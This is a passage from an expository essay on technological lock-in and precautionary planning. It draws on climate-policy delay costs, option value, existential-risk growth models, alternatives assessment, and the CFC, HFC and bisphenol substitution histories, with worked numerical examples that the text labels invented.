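A subsidy of just over 0.1 would persuade the next hill farmer to choose rotation when spraying leads by 21 farms, but it would have to exceed 48 when spraying leads by 500. Unlike the loss on old sprayers, this cost keeps rising as more farms join.

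Other people adapt too. Millers expand to handle the larger harvests, families get used to cheap bread, and workers in the pesticide factories have jobs to defend. Meanwhile, the alternative, crop rotation, becomes harder to adopt. After thirty years, few working farmers have ever managed a rotation, and those who have will soon retire. The government could buy new machinery within a year or two, but training a generation of farmers would take much longer.

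### Collingridge's dilemma

Jablonowski (2006), in *Precaution and Progress*, wants people to look for risks in possible paths of progress in advance, so that precaution stays affordable. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described in 1980 why this is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change has become slow and expensive.

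In the pesticide example, thirty years of spraying showed biologists the soil damage but also made the country dependent on pesticides. Jablonowski rejects adjusting progress only after problems become apparent, because a single mistake can do too much harm. But if nobody knows about a problem yet, planners can only guess which technologies to worry about.

The dilemma is less severe when people can learn about a technology without depending on it. The government could have sprayed a few test fields ten times as heavily as usual, which might have revealed the soil damage within a few years. Test fields are less useful for harms that appear only when everybody uses the technology, such as pests becoming resistant across a whole country.

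Collingridge's own advice was to prefer technologies that people can correct later. For example, the country could have allowed spraying on only half its land. Farmers on the other half would still have known how to rotate crops, and spraying could not have gained an overwhelming lead over rotation. But the country would have had a smaller harvest every year, possibly to guard against a harm that doesn't exist.

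Broeders and Mongelli's *The Paris Agreement ten years later* compares two periods in climate policy. "Reaction time" is how long societies take to respond to scientific warnings, and "intervention time" is the shrinking period in which they can still prevent catastrophe. Lock-in lengthens reaction time, because people who depend on a technology take longer to leave it.

### What delay costs in climate policy

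Delay also raises costs because people have to hurry later. Suppose the country has to move 100 districts off the pesticide within 50 years, and the yearly cost is the square of the number of districts that change over that year, because trainers and seed are scarce. If the government starts at once, it converts 2 districts a year at a cost of 4, or 200 in total. If it waits ten years, it has to convert 2.5 districts a year at a cost of 6.25, or 250 in total. In general, if the work is $Q$, the deadline is $T$ years away, the delay is $N$ years and the yearly cost rises with the $n$th power of speed, the total cost is

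$$C = (T-N)\left(\frac{Q}{T-N}\right)^{n} = \frac{Q^{n}}{(T-N)^{\,n-1}}.$$

Waiting ten years adds 25 per cent to the cost if $n = 2$ and 56 per cent if $n = 3$. The percentage depends on the deadline and on how steeply costs rise, but not on the amount of work. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) derives a similar result for a fixed limit on total carbon emissions.

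When total emissions are limited, delay uses up part of the limit and leaves less time to act. In the model of *Economics of limiting cumulative CO2 emissions* (2017), halving the amount that people may still emit multiplies the cost by about 4.6. Deep cuts are also much harder than shallow ones. *Delayed climate action may leave us with no solution* describes a model by Wang in which cutting the fossil fuel supply by half lowers world output by roughly 5 to 8 per cent, while cutting it by 90 per cent can lower output by 21 to 51 per cent.

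The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), collected results from many larger models. The Council, which advises the US president, reviewed 16 studies with 106 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair reached the same climate target, but one started its policy later. The main analysis used 58 pairs and measured how much delay added to the cost of cutting emissions:

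| How the Council calculated it | Extra cost per decade of delay |
|---|---|
| Average of the 14 pairs with a ten-year delay | 39% |
| A straight line through all 58 pairs | 37% |
| Allowing for the target, and for delays by only some countries | 41% |
| Also allowing for differences between the models | 56% |
| Weakest targets only (above 600 parts per million) | 24% |

The Council's estimate was about 40 per cent. Although the Council was arguing for the Obama administration's climate policy, its main analysis probably understates the cost of delay, because it left out pairs in which delay raised costs by more than 400 per cent or made the target impossible to reach. These pairs mostly had strict targets and long delays.

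Many of these models search for the cheapest path to a target, so their finding that delay raises costs is unsurprising. Ruling out action in the first ten years removes some paths, and the cheapest one left can't cost less than the original. The size of the increase is more informative, but the estimates vary widely. In three models, waiting from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost of meeting one strict target by between 50 and 700 per cent.

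Much of the disagreement is about future technology. In one comparison of ten models, three assumed that power stations could burn plants and store the carbon dioxide underground, which would remove carbon from the air. Two of those three could still reach a strict target after a delay, but none of the other seven could. A government that waits because a model shows it can still meet the target may be relying on a technology that nobody has used on a large scale.

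Early action isn't always cheaper overall. *Endogenous learning for green hydrogen in a sector-coupled energy model for Europe* (2022) compares emission limits of different strictness, all with carbon neutrality by 2050. Not counting climate damage, staying within the limit for 1.5°C costs up to 27 per cent more than for 2°C. By 2050, however, yearly costs differ by only 2 per cent, because people invest early under the stricter limit and equipment gets cheaper as they build more of it. Under the looser limit, they have to rebuild much of the energy system at the end.

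Some much larger figures compare action with no action. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report from BCG and Cambridge on climate change investment* estimates that 3°C of warming could reduce cumulative economic output by 15 to 34 per cent, while investing 1 to 2 per cent would limit warming to 2°C and the damage to 2 to 4 per cent. If these figures are right, the investment is clearly worth making at some point, but they don't show how much it would cost to make it ten years later.

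### The case for waiting

*Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (Wigley, Richels and Edmonds, 1996) makes the best-known argument for cutting emissions later. Different emissions paths can lead to the same concentration of carbon dioxide, and a path with most of the cuts at the end may be cheaper because, in the meantime, invested money grows, technology improves and people learn more about the problem.

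Discounting accounts for the growth of money set aside now to pay a later cost. At 4 per cent a year, 1 set aside today covers a payment of 1.48 in ten years. If the government discounts the cost of converting its 100 districts at 3 per cent, waiting ten years adds only about 4 per cent to the cost, compared with 25 per cent without discounting. At 4 per cent, waiting becomes slightly cheaper than starting at once.

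Waiting for better technology can save even more. Karplus (2025), in *Sustaining the Global Energy Transition*, reports that clean technologies now cost about as much to install as the old ones in some industries, though costs remain formidable in others. A country that waited for prices to fall before buying has saved money. Existing equipment is another reason to wait, because closing a power station at the end of its life costs its owner much less than closing it halfway through.

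People who wait may also learn that they never had to act. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the pesticide harms the soil, an early ban has a 90 per cent chance of being unnecessary.

These are good arguments, but they mostly support starting slowly. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, the four plans for the 100 districts have these costs in today's money:

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Start now, at a steady pace | 86 |
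| Wait ten years, then go at a steady pace | 84 |
| Wait ten years, then speed up gradually | 68 |
| Start now, and speed up gradually | 63 |

The cheapest plan converts less than one district in the first year and about four and a half in the last. Postponing most of the work saves the government money, but postponing all of it would cost more than this plan, because the first few districts are very cheap to convert. The Council of Economic Advisers reports the same pattern in most of the climate models, even though those models already assume that technology improves.

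Technology also doesn't improve just because time passes. The Council points out that many cost reductions come from companies' experience in making a product, and that companies invest in gaining that experience only if they expect customers. A small country can wait for others to buy the early, expensive versions, but if every country waits, the price may not fall.

A slow start works only if people believe the government will speed up later. *Random carbon tax policy and investment into emission abatement technologies* (2024) models an electricity producer that pays a carbon tax and decides when to invest in cleaner equipment. A tax that starts very low and rises at uncertain dates may delay the investment. Real companies seem similarly cautious. In *Climate Investment Irreversibility*, Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues (2026) found that companies generally respond to carbon prices with steps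 they can reverse, such as changing suppliers. They make more hard-to-reverse commitments, such as joint ventures, when carbon prices are stricter or politics is more stable.

### Choices that nobody can undo

The prospect of learning more can also be a reason to act early. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when one choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

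Suppose the country has one meadow left with the wild grasses that breeders might need for a resistant variety. Ploughing it up would yield grain worth 2 in the next ten years and 8 after that. There is a 30 per cent chance that the grasses will turn out to be worth 30, and otherwise they are worth nothing. If the government had to decide once and for all, it would plough, because 10 is more than $0.3 \times 30 = 9$. But if breeders will know in ten years whether the grasses are useful, the government can leave the meadow alone until then. It gives up 2 units of grain, and afterwards keeps the meadow if the grasses are useful and ploughs it if they are not:

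$$0.3 \times 30 + 0.7 \times 8 = 14.6.$$

Leaving the meadow alone is now clearly better. If the government ploughs first, it can't use what the breeders find out.

The possibility of irreversible harm doesn't always favour precaution, because money spent on avoiding it may be just as hard to recover. A company that builds an expensive clean factory can't get its money back if the danger proves imaginary, so it has a reason to wait. Planners have to compare how much would be lost if each irreversible step turned out to be a mistake. The loss from a species dying out or an ice sheet collapsing is permanent and may be very large, while the most a company can lose on a needless factory is the price of building it.

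Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2025), in *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate*, weighed these effects in a model with uncertain warming and extra costs for rapid change. Uncertainty made the best plan more expensive and moved investment earlier, especially in sectors such as heavy industry and agriculture, where emissions are hard to cut. Both effects were stronger when it took longer to learn how the climate would respond, so slow learning was a reason to invest sooner, contrary to what the case for waiting suggests.

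Results like this depend on when people expect to learn more. In *Fixing global carbon emissions*, Yohe criticises some earlier studies, including his own, because their near-term advice depended on arbitrary assumptions about how and when knowledge would improve.

### Preparing without committing

A government that doesn't want to give up a technology can still pay to make giving it up easier. In the simplest version, avoiding the pesticide now costs 10. Avoiding it later costs 40, and the government will have to do this with probability $p$. It can also spend 2 now on preparing an alternative, which lowers the later cost from 40 to 10. The expected costs are:

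| Choice | Expected cost | $p$ = 2% | $p$ = 30% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid now | $10$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | $40p$ | 0.8 | 12 | 36 |
| Prepare | $2 + 10p$ | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |

Preparing is cheaper than waiting when $2 + 10p < 40p$, which is true when $p$ is above about 7 per cent. It is cheaper than avoiding the pesticide now when $2 + 10p < 10$, which is true when $p$ is below 80 per cent. Preparing is the cheapest choice between these two figures, so experts can agree to prepare even if some put the chance at 15 per cent and others at 60 per cent.

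The range depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Preparing is cheapest when $p$ is between |
|---|---|
| None | 7% and 80% |
| The preparation has a 50 per cent chance of failing | 13% and 32% |
| The pesticide does damage worth 20 in the meantime if it is harmful | 7% and 27% |
| The later costs fall 30 years from now, discounted at 5 per cent a year | 29% and 100% |
| Avoiding the pesticide later without preparation costs 1,000 | 0.2% and 80% |

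Preparation protects nobody while the spraying continues, so damage in the meantime strengthens the case for stopping at once. Discounting future costs weakens that case. If the costs of stopping later lie 30 years ahead, stopping now is never the cheapest choice, and preparing is worthwhile only if the danger is fairly likely.

The lower limit partly answers Munthe's worry that there are virtually unlimited risks to prepare for. If a typical hazard has a 1 per cent chance of requiring action, preparing for every such hazard wastes money when late action would cost 40, but is worthwhile when it would cost 1,000. Governments should therefore look first for dangers that would be very expensive to escape later and are cheap to prepare for now. They still need a rough idea of the probabilities, and they need to know that there is an alternative to prepare.

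### Should progress wait until it is safe?

Jablonowski would have people wait until they find a safe alternative. This makes sense only if waiting is safe, and the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it may not be. They study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They mention calls to pause AI development as a recent example of the wish to slow technology down.

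Their argument starts with the hazard rate $\delta_t$, the chance of catastrophe per year at time $t$. The chance that humanity never suffers one is

$$S_\infty = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^\infty \delta_t \, dt,$$

where $X$ is the cumulative risk. If technology stops at a level where the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, $X$ grows without limit and the chance of permanent survival is zero. Now suppose that people continue instead, go through a century with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, and reach a technology that is completely safe. Then $X$ is 0.2 and they have an 82 per cent chance of surviving for good. Someone who cared only about the next hundred years would still choose to stop, because the chance of surviving that century is 90 per cent with a halt and 82 per cent without one.

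The example simply assumes that safety comes in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. In their main model, technology $A$ sets how much people could consume, and they actually consume a share $x$ of it. They give up the rest to reduce the hazard, which is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\ \beta > 1,$$

with $\bar\delta$ as a constant. Because $\alpha$ is positive, better technology is more dangerous if $x$ stays the same. Because $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, people can lower the hazard by keeping their old standard of living and spending everything they gain from new technology on safety.

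Poor societies in this model accept new dangers because extra consumption matters a lot to them. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they pay for more safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and then falls. It falls fast enough to leave a chance of permanent survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure how quickly this value declines with a parameter $\gamma$, which has to be greater than 1.

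In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, $\gamma$ is 1.5, the present hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, and the chance of permanent survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. The hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, but they chose some of the figures to make the illustration clear, so this timing is not a forecast.

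The result also assumes that all technology speeds up together and that policymakers balance consumption and safety optimally, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from optimal. In one of their examples, protective measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology, and speeding up dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of permanent survival to zero. Jablonowski's rule fits such cases well, because protection takes time to develop and greater wealth doesn't speed it up.

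The case for waiting also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. A country with nuclear weapons is in danger for as long as it has them, but a risky experiment may be dangerous only while scientists carry it out. If all the danger comes from new developments, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a complete halt is the safest path. Short of a halt, going faster could then raise the total risk, lower it or make no difference. It is more likely to lower the risk if one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, such as testing waste water for new diseases, than if every laboratory needs its own equipment.

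Even when technology is dangerous simply because it exists, a temporary halt is much less harmful than permanent stagnation. On the simulation's figures, stopping all technology for ten years would add about $10 \times 0.001 = 0.01$ to a cumulative risk of about 0.43, lowering the chance of permanent survival from 65 to about 64.4 per cent. The halt would make people safer overall if they used those ten years to remove more than about 2.3 per cent of the remaining cumulative risk. That seems achievable in principle, but if nobody worked on safety during the halt, it would only add to the danger.

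Most halts would also affect just one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that people may do better by supporting vaccines and discouraging methods of engineering diseases than by speeding up or slowing down all research. They say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

The country with the pesticide could apply Jablonowski's rule to new commitments first. It could ban spraying on additional land while breeders work on the resistant variety, and let farms that already spray continue until they have an alternative. This would cost much less than a complete ban, though the soil on those farms would keep deteriorating.

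## Finding safer alternatives before they are needed

A government can pay to prepare an alternative only if somebody has found one. In the pesticide example, breeders already know that a resistant variety is possible, but people facing a real hazard often don't know of any alternative. The method therefore includes alternatives assessment, which gives them options. Jablonowski lists "Alternative Assessment" among the keywords of *Finding Alternatives to Risk*. The American botanist Mary O'Brien had already argued for it in a book published in 2000. The book's premise, according to the synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, is that people should not damage health or the environment if they have reasonable alternatives.

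### O'Brien's case against asking how much is safe

O'Brien spent much of the 1980s checking official risk assessments for a campaign group in Oregon. In *Beyond Democratization Of Risk Assessment* (2001), a talk published by the environmental network SEHN, she recalls a lawsuit over spraying forests from the air with the insecticide carbaryl. The government's estimate had about ten inputs, and she found grounds for making each one more cautious. For example, officials assumed that skin absorbs 5 per cent of the carbaryl that touches it, but an experiment on volunteers had measured over 70 per cent. Because such errors multiply, if ten inputs are each half what they should be, their product is about a thousand times too low. The judge dismissed her objections as "nitpicking".

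O'Brien also describes how the safe level of a weedkiller, dacthal, changed after it turned up in Oregon wells at 431 micrograms per litre. The draft guideline was 500. A year later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a new one of 3,500, based on the same 1963 rat study. The agency now assumed the drinker was a 70-kilogram adult rather than a 20-kilogram child, and it divided by a safety factor of 100 instead of 1,000. Those two changes alone would have raised the guideline 35-fold, so something else in the calculation must have become about five times stricter. O'Brien doesn't mention this stricter change, which makes the revision look a little less one-sided than she suggests. But a "safe" level that can rise sevenfold without new evidence is a weak basis for a decision.

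O'Brien (1993), in *Risk Assessment in the Northern Rockies*, objects to the question risk assessors ask, so better numbers would not have satisfied her. She writes that they work out how much damage to allow, when they could work out how little damage people could do. They study one chemical at a time although everybody is exposed to mixtures, and they decide for other people which risks are acceptable. They also look only at business as usual, so they never consider better ways of doing the same job.

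Her best example is the US Forest Service. After campaigners won five court rulings against herbicide spraying in Pacific Northwest forests, a court stopped all of the agency's spraying in Washington and Oregon. Officials asked the campaigners how to stay out of court. One of their two conditions was that the agency develop a credible plan using as little herbicide as possible and compare it with its other plans. The campaigners spent two years contributing to that plan, drawing on foresters who already managed well without herbicides, and the agency finally chose a very similar one.

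This account comes from the winning side. The Forest Service looked for alternatives only after it had lost the right to spray, although RACHEL's *Making Good Decisions* points out that American law had required federal agencies to examine all reasonable alternatives since 1969. A duty to compare alternatives may achieve little if an agency can fill the list with plans it never intends to adopt.

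O'Brien wants people to begin with a goal, such as no toxic chemicals in breast milk, then list ways to reach it and analyse the harms and benefits of each. Backcasting follows the same order. Starting with a goal also gives her an answer to the complaint that precaution would forbid everything. Tom Webster of Boston University remarked that under the precautionary principle people would have said no to agriculture. Officials may well say no if they start with farming and ask whether it is harmful enough to restrict, but starting with the goal of feeding people means they have to compare farming with hunger.

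Her approach still needs estimates of risk, but less accurate ones are sometimes enough to compare options. If planners compare spraying carbaryl from aircraft with spraying it by hand, both estimates depend on how much carbaryl the skin absorbs, so an error in that figure does not change which method looks safer. When planners compare carbaryl with a different chemical, the errors no longer cancel, so they need to know about both chemicals.

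### From a need to a working replacement

The procedure begins by defining the function that people need, and a narrow definition can rule out good answers. If officials in the country with the pesticide say they need to kill pests, they will mostly find other pesticides. If they say they need to get food to people, they can consider the whole food supply. Suppose the country harvests 100 units of grain and 15 spoil before anyone eats them. Crop rotation would lower the harvest to 90, but if better storage also cut spoilage to 5 per cent, 85.5 units would reach people, slightly more than the 85 that do today.

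The next step is to list ways of providing the function, including doing without the product altogether. The list might look like this (all figures invented):

| Option | Danger to the soil | Grain reaching people | Years to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep spraying | Serious | 85 | 0 |
| Spray a chemical relative of the pesticide | Untested | 85 | 2 |
| Grow a resistant variety | Low | 81 | 22 |
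| Rotate crops | Low | 76.5 | 25 |
| Rotate crops and build better stores | Low | 85.5 | 25 |

Planners then screen the options for hazards before they compare performance and cost. If they instead added up points for safety, yield and price, the related pesticide could win with 2, 10 and 9 points against 9, 6 and 5 for rotation, because its high yield and low price would make up for the damage to the soil. Screening prevents this by removing any option that fails on safety, however well it does otherwise. Planners also have to investigate untested options further, because otherwise the least-studied option has the best chance of passing.

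Planners test the remaining options on trial farms in different regions, since a method that works in the hills may fail on the plains. Finally, they work out who has to change what and by when. The variety would take 22 years and rotation 25, so planners in a country that needs an alternative within ten years return to the list for a temporary measure, such as larger grain reserves.

### Replacing the chemicals that destroyed ozone

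Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began as a safer alternative. Early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases, and around 1930 chemists replaced them with CFCs, which were neither. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, destroying the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) made its first global statement on the danger a year later (WMO, 2025).

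Manufacturers of spray cans could already replace CFCs with pumps, roll-ons or hydrocarbon gases such as butane, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. Producers studied substitutes in the 1970s, but DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its search around 1980 when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. By then British scientists had found the Antarctic ozone hole. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) dates the discovery to 1985 and names man-made chemicals as the primary cause of the hole.

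Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 with only part of the answer in hand. Air conditioners already used HCFCs, which damage ozone much less than CFCs. Chemists also knew of HFCs, which contain no chlorine, but companies still had to develop factories, lubricants and safety tests for them. The first timetable was cautious, and governments tightened it as substitutes arrived:

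| Agreement | What industrialised countries had to do about the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze consumption at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by half from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End it by 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010, and a common fund that still operates helped them pay. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on 695 million dollars for the fund's next three years, including 335 million carried over.

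The 1987 timetable was not strictly a backcast from a safe ozone layer. Emissions so far exceeded what the atmosphere could remove that halving them would have left concentrations rising for decades. Negotiators seem to have chosen a cut they could agree on. But it gave companies reason to expect a market for substitutes, and once those existed, governments could accept the goal needed to protect the ozone layer. If refrigeration had depended on CFCs with no prospect of a substitute, governments would have had to weigh spoiled food and medicines against the loss of the ozone layer.

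Recovery is slow because the gases last so long. CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, stays in the air for about a century on average. If all releases stopped, the share left after $t$ years would be roughly $e^{-t/100}$, which is 78 per cent after 25 years and 61 per cent after 50. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by a third since about 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. It also repeats the projection from the last complete scientific assessment, published in 2022, that under current policies ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

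This trend is hard to judge from a single year. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. That is roughly 10 to 20 per cent of its greatest extent this year. The cuts have therefore made a real difference, although weather can still hide it.

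The treaty also had a gap, because it exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of them would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces a delay in recovery to industrial emissions of this kind. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of the substances they set out to control, so the exempted uses now matter more.

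### The warming caused by the substitutes

HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars, warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. CFC-12 warms it more than 10,000 times as much, so the switch at first reduced both ozone damage and warming. But HFC use was going to grow, because billions more people would buy refrigerators and air conditioners.

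A better option for many refrigerators appeared as early as 1993, when a German manufacturer working with Greenpeace began to sell models cooled by hydrocarbons, which neither destroy ozone nor cause much warming. Chemists had abandoned such gases sixty years before because they burn, but a household refrigerator needs only a small amount. Companies that screened refrigerants for ozone damage, toxicity and flammability had good reason to choose HFCs. If they had given warming the same weight, more of them might have chosen hydrocarbons and made the equipment safe against fire.

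Governments corrected this in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. WMO counted 164 parties that had ratified the amendment. The correction came about 25 years after HFCs went on sale, and industries had to replace their equipment a second time. The phase-down is also hard to check. Air measurements show more HFC-23, one of the strongest HFCs, than countries' reports can explain. At their 2026 meeting, the parties agreed to encourage countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked scientists for further analysis.

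### Bisphenol A and its relatives

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard, clear plastic and the linings of food cans. Manufacturers also used it in the coating that makes print appear on till receipts. It weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen, and from about 2008 worries about its use in baby bottles turned "BPA-free" into a selling point. Many makers of receipt paper switched to bisphenol S, which has a very similar shape and worked in the same machines. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed the laboratory and animal research on bisphenol S and another relative, bisphenol F, and concluded that both had hormonal activity much like BPA's. Critics call such a switch a regrettable substitution.

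The hazard screen failed. Bisphenol S had passed because few people had looked for the harm that made bisphenol A unwelcome, although its structure was a reason to look there first. An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 60 per cent of a harmful chemical's close relatives share its hazard, compared with 5 per cent of unrelated chemicals, and a test catches the hazard in 80 per cent of harmful chemicals without ever giving a false alarm. For a relative that passes the test, the remaining chance of harm is

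$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4} \approx 23\%,$$

while for an unrelated chemical it is about 1 per cent. A company that asks the same evidence of both is treating them very differently in terms of risk.

Defining the function narrowly made the failure more likely. In 2014 the EPA compared about twenty chemicals that could develop the print on receipts, and found none that was of low concern for every hazard it considered. But shops may not need such a chemical, because customers need a record of what they paid, and many would accept an email or no receipt at all. Regulators also encouraged close substitutes by restricting bisphenol A by name. The European Union moved away from this in late 2024, when it banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food and extended the rules to other hazardous bisphenols.

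### Avoiding one risk by adding another

HFCs and bisphenol S support a broader criticism that people who act against one danger often create another. The policy analyst Indur Goklany made this criticism in *The Precautionary Principle* (2001). His best-known case is DDT, an insecticide that harms birds and persists in the environment. Rich countries without malaria could give it up with little harm. Where mosquitoes still spread the disease, ending the spraying of houses could kill people, so a precautionary worldwide ban might raise the total risk.

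Goklany wanted people to apply precaution to both sides of a decision and offered rules for ranking the dangers. Other things being equal, threats to human life come before threats to other species, and immediate or well-established threats come before distant or doubtful ones. Irreversible harms get extra weight. These rules work well for DDT, where malaria deaths are certain and happening now. They conflict in the pesticide example, because the hunger that would follow a ban is immediate, while the soil loss is uncertain but permanent. Since slow dangers usually look doubtful until late, a government that gave most weight to immediacy and certainty would keep finding reasons to spray.

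Searching for alternatives reduces this conflict but does not remove it. The Stockholm Convention, which restricts DDT, lets countries use the chemical against disease-carrying insects where they lack safe, effective and affordable alternatives. A country can therefore keep spraying houses with DDT until it has enough bed nets and other insecticides, at which point it may no longer have to choose between protecting birds and protecting children.

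Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who has written about such trade-offs since the 1990s, blames narrow institutions for much of the problem. An agency with one mission has little reason to count the harm it causes in another agency's field, and the people harmed may have no voice in the decision. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) asks decision-makers to look for the side effects of each option, weigh them to reduce overall risk, and search for "risk-superior moves" that lower several risks together. His example is airbags, which saved adults but killed children. Putting children in the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the passenger reduced the danger to children while still protecting adults.

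A strict version of the idea says that option $a$ is superior to option $b$ if

$$r_i(a) \le r_i(b) \text{ for every risk } i, \text{ and } r_i(a) < r_i(b) \text{ for at least two of them.}$$

Nobody has to decide how many cases of poisoning equal one fire, because $a$ is never worse. This is a real answer to Goklany's criticism whenever such an option exists. The difficulty lies in the words "every risk". The table gives invented yearly chances of famine, per 100,000, for the country with the pesticide:

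| Option | Soil failure | Pests | New crop disease | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep spraying | 100 | 4 | 2 | 106 |
| Ban the pesticide now | 5 | 10,000 | 2 | 10,007 |
| One resistant variety everywhere | 5 | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| Several resistant varieties | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Planners who consider only soil and pests will find planting a single variety superior to spraying. It is no longer superior when they add crop disease, because one new strain could destroy identical plants on every farm. Planting several varieties is still superior to spraying, because it lowers the danger from soil failure and pests and leaves the danger from crop disease unchanged. It is also the only choice that meets the country's goal of 10 per 100,000. But adding another risk could change this result too. HFCs looked superior to CFCs in refrigerators until people accounted for how much worldwide use of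 HFCs would grow.

Planners cannot study every possible side effect. Wiener suggests asking how important a side effect might be, how much studying it could improve the decision, and what the study would cost, including the delay. This avoids paralysis, but planners cannot ask these questions about a side effect that nobody has imagined.

### When no option is better on every count

Most choices will probably leave some trade-off. If the country could breed only one resistant variety, it should still prefer 27 to 106, even though disease would become a greater danger. That comparison is easy because all the figures are chances of the same famine. When an option trades cancers for warming, planners have to decide how much each matters, and an assessment of alternatives can only make that judgement explicit. Jablonowski's minimax rule doesn't help much either, since every option may have a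 catastrophe among its possible outcomes.

The Montreal Protocol handled one such case by exempting essential uses. In 1996, many people with asthma still relied on CFC inhalers, and no tested replacement was ready for all of them. Governments allowed CFC production to continue for uses that were necessary for health or safety and had no feasible alternative, and they reviewed these exemptions regularly while companies developed new inhalers. Patients kept their medicine, and the exemption was too small to stop the ozone layer from recovering. The new inhalers mostly used HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, so the switch still left a smaller problem.

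Regular reviews suit dangers that people can survive and learn from. Wiener recommends them for much of risk regulation, including checks for unexpected side effects, but he makes an exception for catastrophes that could end civilisation, where nobody would be left to correct the policy. He thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest there, but he still insists on checking whether the precaution could cause a catastrophe of its own. If it could, and no superior option exists, people have to compare two disasters they have never experienced, using estimates they cannot test by waiting to see what happens.

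## What science must be able to show

To plan backwards from a risk goal, people need scientists to recognise a hazard before society depends on its source, model how people's actions change the risk, show that an alternative works, and verify that the country has reached its goal. Scientists can usually do each of these in part for familiar technologies. With a new technology, recognition and verification tend to fail first, because nobody has seen the harm yet and there is little experience to learn from.

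### Recognising hazards, modelling them and testing alternatives

Molina and Rowland could warn about CFCs in 1974, years before anyone found the Antarctic ozone hole, because chemists already knew a good deal about how chlorine reacts with ozone. The biologists in the country with the pesticide had no such theory about its soil organisms, so they could only run tests, which detect only the kinds of harm someone thought to look for. Early warnings are therefore least likely when a technology is really new, which is one half of Collingridge's dilemma.

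Scientists can model the effect of an action well when it depends mainly on physics or chemistry. They know how fast CFC-12 leaves the air, so they can predict what a ban will achieve. People are harder to model because they respond to the measure itself. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, Derbyshire (2026) gives the example of banks, which look for ways around each new financial regulation, so the risk reappears elsewhere. Farmers might likewise respond to a limit on one pesticide by using more of another.

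As for alternatives, trial farms can show within a few years that a resistant variety yields enough grain, but they can't show that no disease will ever destroy it. Breeders may point to their past successes. Suppose someone who has no idea how often a method works sees it succeed $n$ times out of $n$. The chance they should then give to the next attempt is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After five safe varieties in a row, the formula gives about 86 per cent. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use it to show that a good record with one way of writing software proves little about the next program. They consider even this result optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new project is just like the old ones.

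### How much a clean record proves

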